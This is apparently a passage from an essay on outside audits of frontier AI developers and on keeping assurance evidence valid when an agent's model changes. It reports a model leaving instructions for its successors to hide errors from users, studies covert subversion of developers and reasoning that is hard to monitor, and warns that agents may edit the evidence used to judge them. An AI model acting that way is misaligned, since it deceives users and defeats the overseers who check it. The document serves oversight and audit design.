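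These terms apply only to METR, the only outside evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic also works with Accenture, a consultancy, and pays it directly. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. This seems right, because an Accenture team that criticised Anthropic harshly could damage a partnership worth far more than the audit fee.

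The other three arrangements at OpenAI differ a good deal from Apollo's. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and may set its own priorities within that run. Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after training. Goodfire will study models' internals, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for this work is OpenAI's own researchers. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to hired engineering help than to an audit. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) makes the same point and repeats a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars.

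The companies reasonably worry about leaks, and the risk justifies some redactions. An evaluator who knows one developer's methods could take them to a rival, and evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

METR's November report on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research shows what readers lose when a company redacts findings. METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing at about twice the earlier pace (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR did say that some of the findings most important to its conclusions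 about risk were missing. Readers therefore know about the gap, but they have to trust METR instead of Anthropic about the bottlenecks.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo's task is to find out whether OpenAI's models might covertly work against their developers, which it calls subversion. It will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests, including deliberate attempts to provoke subversion, do not bring it out.
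3. Models have not attempted subversion when OpenAI has used them internally.
4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Fixed claims are a good start because each could turn out to be false. To test the first claim, Apollo can look at what models did in training and what rewards they got for it. If a model scored higher when it hid its mistakes, it had an incentive to hide them. UA.News reports that OpenAI had already seen GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

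The second claim depends heavily on the word "strong". Apollo could make it more informative by running the same tests on a model trained to subvert its developer and reporting how often the tests exposed it.

The third claim covers everything the models did in the chosen period. One clear attempt would refute it, but checking a sample could not prove it. By the rule of three, 30,000 clean work sessions picked at random would rule out only rates above 1 in 10,000. If staff had run 10 million sessions, almost 1,000 attempts could still have occurred.

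If the fourth claim is false, a clean result on the third is also weak evidence, because reviewers could have missed the attempts in the sessions they read. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra often writes down little of its reasoning, so the fourth claim may be the hardest to support.

Apollo plans two reports, one on incentives in training and the other on tests, internal use and detection. Each will give the methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions Apollo could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions and what readers can no longer judge.

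A stricter rule covers what employees say. Apollo can publish information from a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that his team switched off a monitor for a week in June. If Apollo finds a settings log that confirms this, it can publish the fact. If Apollo finds no independent evidence and OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule prevents Apollo from publishing rumors, but it also lets OpenAI block evidence that may exist only in people's memories.

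### METR's proposal and Altman's pledge

On 14 October METR published *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which divides such assessments into three parts. An alignment assessment would analyse a developer's internal incidents and examine whether training may be hiding evidence of something worse. A control assessment would examine whether internal agents could do serious harm without being caught. A third assessment would measure how much AI is speeding up the developer's own progress. METR also wants private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

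OpenAI's agreement with METR is narrower. The first phase covers one training run, and OpenAI concedes in a footnote, quoted by Mother Jones, that the scope is "less expansive" than in METR's proposal for alignment assessments. METR can sample versions of the model from that run, transcripts of its behaviour, and monitoring records. The proposal would ideally also have given METR the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, so that it could run independent experiments. A single large run is still a sensible place to start, as long as nobody assumes a clean result covers OpenAI's other models. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

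The programme falls further short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators on 12 September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees at all, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation, which may well deter employees from reporting something awkward.

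OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not approved and have a way to get official statements about what they learn informally. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme, which OpenAI set up voluntarily, but says, correctly on the published terms, that it does not meet Altman's pledge.

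The argument became more bitter after OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety. They later said they worried the company was retreating from embedded evaluation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators in the Hugging Face investigation. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to drop quietly. OpenAI publicly defended the programme as a first phase, not a retreat. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, describes the company as "feeling forced" to dismiss the three. The timing doesn't show that OpenAI dismissed them for defending outside access. Korbak has a grievance, but he also knows from experience what evaluators ask for, and anyone can check his criticism of the access against the published terms.

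### Voluntary promises and audit laws

OpenAI says its assessments also support its commitments under the White House accord, which it signed in September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to independent reviews, but the accord is voluntary, so nobody can go to court over a review that was too narrow.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and to state how far outsiders took part in assessing each new frontier model, but it doesn't require them to pass an audit. Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells a credit-scoring system like the one that assessed Alice will generally check its own compliance. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028.

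The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, is still pending. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz describes a leaked Anthropic draft as a variation on that bill. The draft would have overridden a good deal of state law. A similar federal law could displace state requirements such as Illinois's before the first audit. For now, outside evaluators can examine a frontier developer largely on terms it accepts.

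Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is flattering, because a bank examiner works for a public authority with legal powers and the bank can't choose someone else. METR says it works for the public, but it is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed. A court can compel a company to hand over evidence, though usually only after something has gone wrong. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control".

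### Licensed verifiers and credit ratings

Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, proposes that the government set safety standards in terms of outcomes and license private organisations to check whether developers meet them. Developers that chose to take part would need a certificate from a licensed verifier and would get some protection from lawsuits. A verifier that failed to secure the required outcomes could lose its licence. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed a similar scheme in 2023, in which the private organisations could also impose penalties.

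This arrangement is attractive because elected governments should decide how much risk the public bears, while specialists are better at measuring that risk. Verifiers that competed for work would also have a reason to improve methods that are still poor.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, expects verifiers to compete by doing the minimum the government requires, as quickly and cheaply as possible. Some customers might even prefer a lax verifier, because much of the harm from an AI failure could fall on other people. Scholl compares verifiers with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crash. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If the agency was reluctant to give the top rating, AAA, the bank could go to a more lenient competitor. The agencies had government approval too, but any penalty for an inaccurate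 rating was years away and never large enough to threaten them, while a strict agency would have lost business at once.

The comparison is persuasive where developers choose and pay their verifiers. Scholl notes that FTX's accountants paid a fine of only $745,000 after the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed. A verifier earning $1 million a year from one developer would lose more by offending that client than by paying such a fine.

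Defenders could reply that a regulator can assign the verifiers. Scholl answers that random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to improve the science. But the regulator could plant faults in test systems and give more work to the verifiers that find more of them, rather than assigning it purely at random. If one verifier found nine of ten planted faults and another found four, and the regulator shared out the work in proportion, the first would get 69 per cent of it. Verifiers would then compete to find faults, and careless ones would lose work long before an accident exposed them.

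There is some evidence that changing how auditors are chosen, paid and checked makes their reports more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much random assignment achieved alone. Pollution from a chimney is also much easier to remeasure than a model's willingness to deceive.

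Another reply is that the arrangements of autumn 2026 already have part of this problem, because developers choose their evaluators and no evaluator holds a licence that could be revoked. METR avoids the worst of the problem by refusing payment, but it already struggles to hire and can't audit a whole industry. Scholl's argument is therefore a good reason to stop developers from choosing and paying their verifiers, but a weaker reason to oppose licensing.

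### Questions for an audit report

The finance director could arrange a better audit than most frontier developers get, since her bank statements contain few secrets worth stealing. Whoever does the work, her visitor can ask the same questions of the report that a reader could ask of Apollo's or METR's:

1. Which claim did the auditor check, for which version and period? METR's summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 says outright that it does not assess the model's alignment.
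2. Who chose the auditor, who paid, and what else does the auditor sell to the company?
3. What did the auditor ask to see and not get?
4. Who picked the employees the auditor interviewed, and could others come forward in private?
5. How many records did the auditor examine, out of how many, and who drew the sample?
6. How often does this auditor find planted faults with the same methods?
7. What did the company remove or edit, and could the missing material change the conclusion?
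8. Which conclusions rest on the company's word, including its word that it has fixed something? In its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, METR tried to mark every conclusion that drew on evidence the public could not see.

If the report on the payments agent doesn't answer the third question, the visitor should telephone the auditor, not the finance director.

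## Keeping the evidence valid when the system changes

In July an outside auditor reports that the agent's payments are under control. In late August, on working day 40 of the new quarter, the supplier replaces the model inside the agent with a newer one. The company has changed nothing itself, and the agent keeps paying invoices. But the trial and the auditor's report covered the agent with the old model, which the company no longer runs.

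A test supports a claim only while the running system resembles the tested one in the ways that matter to the claim. A new model can end that resemblance, and so can new instructions, access to another mailbox or permission to pay Polish suppliers. A test can also become outdated when outsiders change their behaviour, even if the agent stays the same. If fraudsters start forging delivery notes in August, a trial that contained no forged notes is no longer a good guide to how well the agent works.

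### What each piece of evidence depends on

The finance director can't repeat every test after every change, so she needs to know beforehand which changes cancel which evidence. The procedure has six steps:

1. Attach each piece of evidence to the version it came from and the assumptions it depends on.
2. Name the events that would cancel it.
3. Watch for those events.
4. When one happens, restrict the agent.
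5. Retest whatever the event affected.
6. Record who lifted the restriction, when, and on what evidence.

The first two steps give her a register.

| Evidence | Events that cancel it | After a change of model |
|---|---|---|
| The bank rejected test transfers above 10,000 euros and to unlisted accounts | The bank changes its settings, or the agent gets another account | Still valid |
| The agent made no unauthorised payments in a trial of 30,000 invoices | A new model, instruction, tool, kind of invoice or type of fraud | No longer valid |
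| Staff noticed 59 planted departures out of 59 | New monitoring software, staff or rota | Partly valid, because the new model may go wrong in ways the monitoring program doesn't recognise |
| Staff stopped the agent in unannounced drills | New passwords, a new bank or new night staff | Still valid |

For the third step, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends writing down the assumption, the signal that would show it has failed, how often to check that signal, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who is responsible. In the trial, the assumption is that the agent runs on the February model. The signal could be the version number returned with each answer, and any difference from the February version would cross the threshold. The head of accounts could be responsible for lowering the payment limit within an hour.

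The best restriction is to go back to the old model, if the supplier still offers it. Otherwise she might lower the limit from 10,000 to 1,000 euros. If a fifth of the invoices exceed the new limit, staff will have to check 200 a day. At five minutes each, that would occupy slightly more than two full-time clerks. The most the agent could pay out in a day without approval would fall from 10 million euros to 800,000. Dykstra recommends reducing an agent's authority in this way as the evidence for it weakens.

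How much to retest depends on the change. A new greeting in the agent's e-mails may need only a few checks, while a new model needs a new trial. A decision not to retest should also be recorded, because somebody may have to explain it later.

### How long the company relies on a lapsed claim

Accountable partial understanding requires an organisation to keep its understanding up to date, and Dykstra suggests two measures to test whether it does. Evidence linkage measures whether someone can trace each claim behind an action to evidence they can inspect, to stated assumptions and to a responsible person. Invalidation latency is the time an organisation takes to recognise that its earlier understanding no longer applies. He gives no formula or results for either, but invalidation latency is easy to work out for the payments agent.

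Suppose the supplier replaces the model at the start of day 40, and the agent's owner notices at the start of day 43. The latency is three working days, and the agent pays 1,000 invoices a day:

3 × 1,000 = 3,000 invoices paid under a lapsed claim

Most or all of those payments may be right, but the company had no test result for the new model to justify expecting that. If it checks them afterwards and finds no errors, the rule of three rules out only error rates above 1 in 1,000 for the new model, ten times the rate the finance director promised. Any errors it does find will be in payments that left the two-hour queue days earlier. If the owner takes another two days to lower the limit, the total rises to 5,000 invoices, so she should measure how long the restriction takes as well as the discovery.

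A program could compare the version number with the register before it releases each payment, which would bring the latency close to zero. But the supplier might change the model without changing its version number, much as some developers in Zhu's study replaced documents under an old label. So she could also have the agent process the same 200 stored invoices every morning and count the answers that change. If a new model would treat 2 per cent of invoices differently, there is a 98 per cent chance that at least one of the 200 answers will change. If it would treat only 1 in 1,000 differently, the chance is 18 per cent. A language model's answers can vary even when the model hasn't changed, so she also needs to know how many normally change from one morning to the next. A contract that requires the supplier to announce new models a month ahead would be simpler, if she can get one.

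Noticing the new model doesn't help much if nobody knows what it affects. If the trial record doesn't include the model's name, the owner may hear about the replacement on day 40 and still not realise that the trial no longer counts. Suppose a reviewer can trace 34 of the assurance case's 40 claims to evidence, assumptions and a responsible person. Linkage is then 85 per cent, and any of the other six claims could lapse unnoticed.

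Latency can be measured only for changes that people noticed, so it doesn't show what they missed. Dykstra therefore suggests that auditors introduce changes on purpose, such as an altered prompt or a new tool permission, and check whether the organisation identifies the affected claims, narrows the system's authority and updates its register of unknowns. The finance director could run this test on a copy of the agent that can't send money. She should also keep the register and the stored tests where the agent can't edit them, since Dykstra warns that agents may alter the evidence used to judge them.

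### Assurance cases that follow the system

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists as an open problem when and how developers should update a safety case after deployment. Later that year, Cârlan and colleagues proposed an answer in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*. A developer would write its safety case in a form that software can check, and would link the claims to current data about the system. When the data change, the software would flag the claims that may no longer hold, and people would decide what to do about them.

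The proposal relies on safety performance indicators, which Cârlan and colleagues took from UL 4600, the standard for autonomous vehicles. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has come to harm.

The obvious indicator for the finance director's second subclaim is the number of unauthorised payments, but it is slow because even the highest rate she allows averages only one every ten working days. The number of invoices that the agent refers to a person can reveal a change sooner. Suppose it normally refers 50 of 1,000 invoices a day, and she sets the threshold at 75. If invoices are independent, the count would cross that threshold by chance about once in ten years. A new model that refers 100 in 1,000 would almost certainly cross it on the first day, but one that refers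 60 would take more than 30 working days on average. She also needs a threshold for unusually low counts, because a careless model might refer fewer invoices than before.

Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their system on a template for a safety case about a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The demonstration shows how the parts fit together, but it didn't test a model in service, so it can't show how many changes the software would catch or how many false alarms it would raise. Two years later, Dykstra still describes the mechanisms for detecting lapsed evidence and finding the affected claims as largely unspecified. Such software can also monitor only the assumptions that somebody has written down. It would not have flagged the double payments, because nobody had written down that the agent couldn't see earlier payments.

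### How much old evidence carries over

A new trial of 30,000 invoices takes 30 working days. If the supplier changes its model every 60 working days and the finance director repeats the full trial each time, the agent will be under restriction half the time. She would therefore like to give the old results some weight when assessing the new model.

One reason to accept an update is that the new model comes from the same developer, does the same job and probably scores better on standard tests. Another is that fraudsters may have learned the old model's weaknesses. But nobody can tell from the new model's weights which of the old model's behaviours it has kept, and a model can improve on average while getting worse in one respect that matters. For example, OpenAI considers GPT-6 Astra better aligned than its predecessor, but its chain of thought is harder to monitor. *Towards Trustworthy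 Embodied Intelligence* warns against deploying an update merely because its average benchmark score has gone up.

The value of the old record depends on how sure she is that the new model is no worse. Suppose she was 95 per cent sure that the old agent made at most one error in 100,000 invoices, and is 80 per cent sure that the new model is at least as good. If she gives no credit for the remaining 20 per cent, her confidence in the new agent starts at

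0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76

She needs about 19,900 clean invoices to get back to 95 per cent by the conservative method she used for the original design. If she were 95 per cent sure that the new model is no worse, about 8,000 would be enough. If she were only 50 per cent sure, she would need about 33,800, so the old record would save her no testing.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that even this method may not work for AI systems, because nobody understands their design well enough to justify the starting confidence. A supplier's claim that the new model is "an improvement" does not justify setting that confidence at 80 per cent.

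Because she kept the 30,000 trial invoices and knows the right answer to each, she can instead run them all through the new model and have a program compare its decisions with the old ones. Where the two agree, the earlier check still applies. If they differ on 150 invoices, a person can examine those in 12.5 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for the original trial. If none of the 150 is an unauthorised payment, she again has evidence for a rate below 1 in 10,000, at least for invoices like those in the trial.

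So she can reuse the test even though its old result is no longer valid. The stored invoices will slowly go out of date as suppliers and frauds change, and they become useless if the model's developer has trained on them. They also can't replace tests of whole conversations, because the new model may ask a supplier a question that the old one never asked, and there would be no recorded reply. She should add several days of fresh invoices and repeat the conversations from the beginning.

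### When the law requires a new assessment

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a high-risk system, such as the one that scored Alice, must repeat its conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". A conformity assessment is the process of showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page does not yet include the 2026 amendments.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains the Act's definition of a substantial modification. The original assessment must not have foreseen or planned for the change, and the change must either affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, uses the looser test of a change that "may affect" compliance. The difference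 matters when a developer installs a new model, because nobody knows whether the model affects compliance until someone tests it.

In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a system that ranks job applicants, and the vendor later swaps the underlying model, which significantly changes the system's accuracy. CERRE leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. The answer depends partly on whether the original assessment anticipated such updates, and developers choose how broadly to write that assessment. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on this question.

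Aviation has a stricter starting point, at least for the software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft. Zietsman summarises DO-330, the rules for these tools, and describes the change plans that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses for medical devices containing AI.

| Rules | What cancels the old approval | What the developer can avoid repeating |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unforeseen change that affects compliance or alters the purpose | Tests of aspects the change did not affect, under the Commission's general guide to product rules |
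| DO-330, aviation tools | A change to the tool, or a change in its surroundings unless the applicant shows that they are equivalent | Whatever an impact analysis shows to be still valid |
| FDA change plans | A change outside the plan, or performance below the level it sets | A new submission for changes the plan already covers |

The aviation rule fits the evidence best for a new model, because anyone who wants to keep using old results has to show that they still apply. The FDA's approach is more practical for a product that changes every few months, provided the plan is specific. A plan to install any newer model from the same supplier would permit almost anything, so the plan needs a test that a bad model could fail, such as a requirement that the model make no unauthorised payment on the 30,000 stored invoices.

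None of these rules deals well with systems that depend on one another. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate afterwards to decide how readily to raise an alarm. The first system's developer updates it within an approved plan, making it more accurate for elderly patients. But if the update moves a patient from high risk to low, the second system will wait longer before it calls a nurse. Nobody has modified the second system or tested it with the new estimates. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's draft guidelines assess linked systems together for high-risk status if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person. If regulators applied the same principle to updates, somebody would have to test the two hospital systems together.

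The finance director has the same problem on a smaller scale. The program that blocks second payments recognises a delivery by its number, which comes from the warehouse's software. If the warehouse installs an update that renumbers old deliveries, the program will stop recognising repeats, even though nobody has changed the program, the agent or its model. Her register therefore needs an entry for the warehouse software, and the warehouse manager needs to know who to call before updating it.
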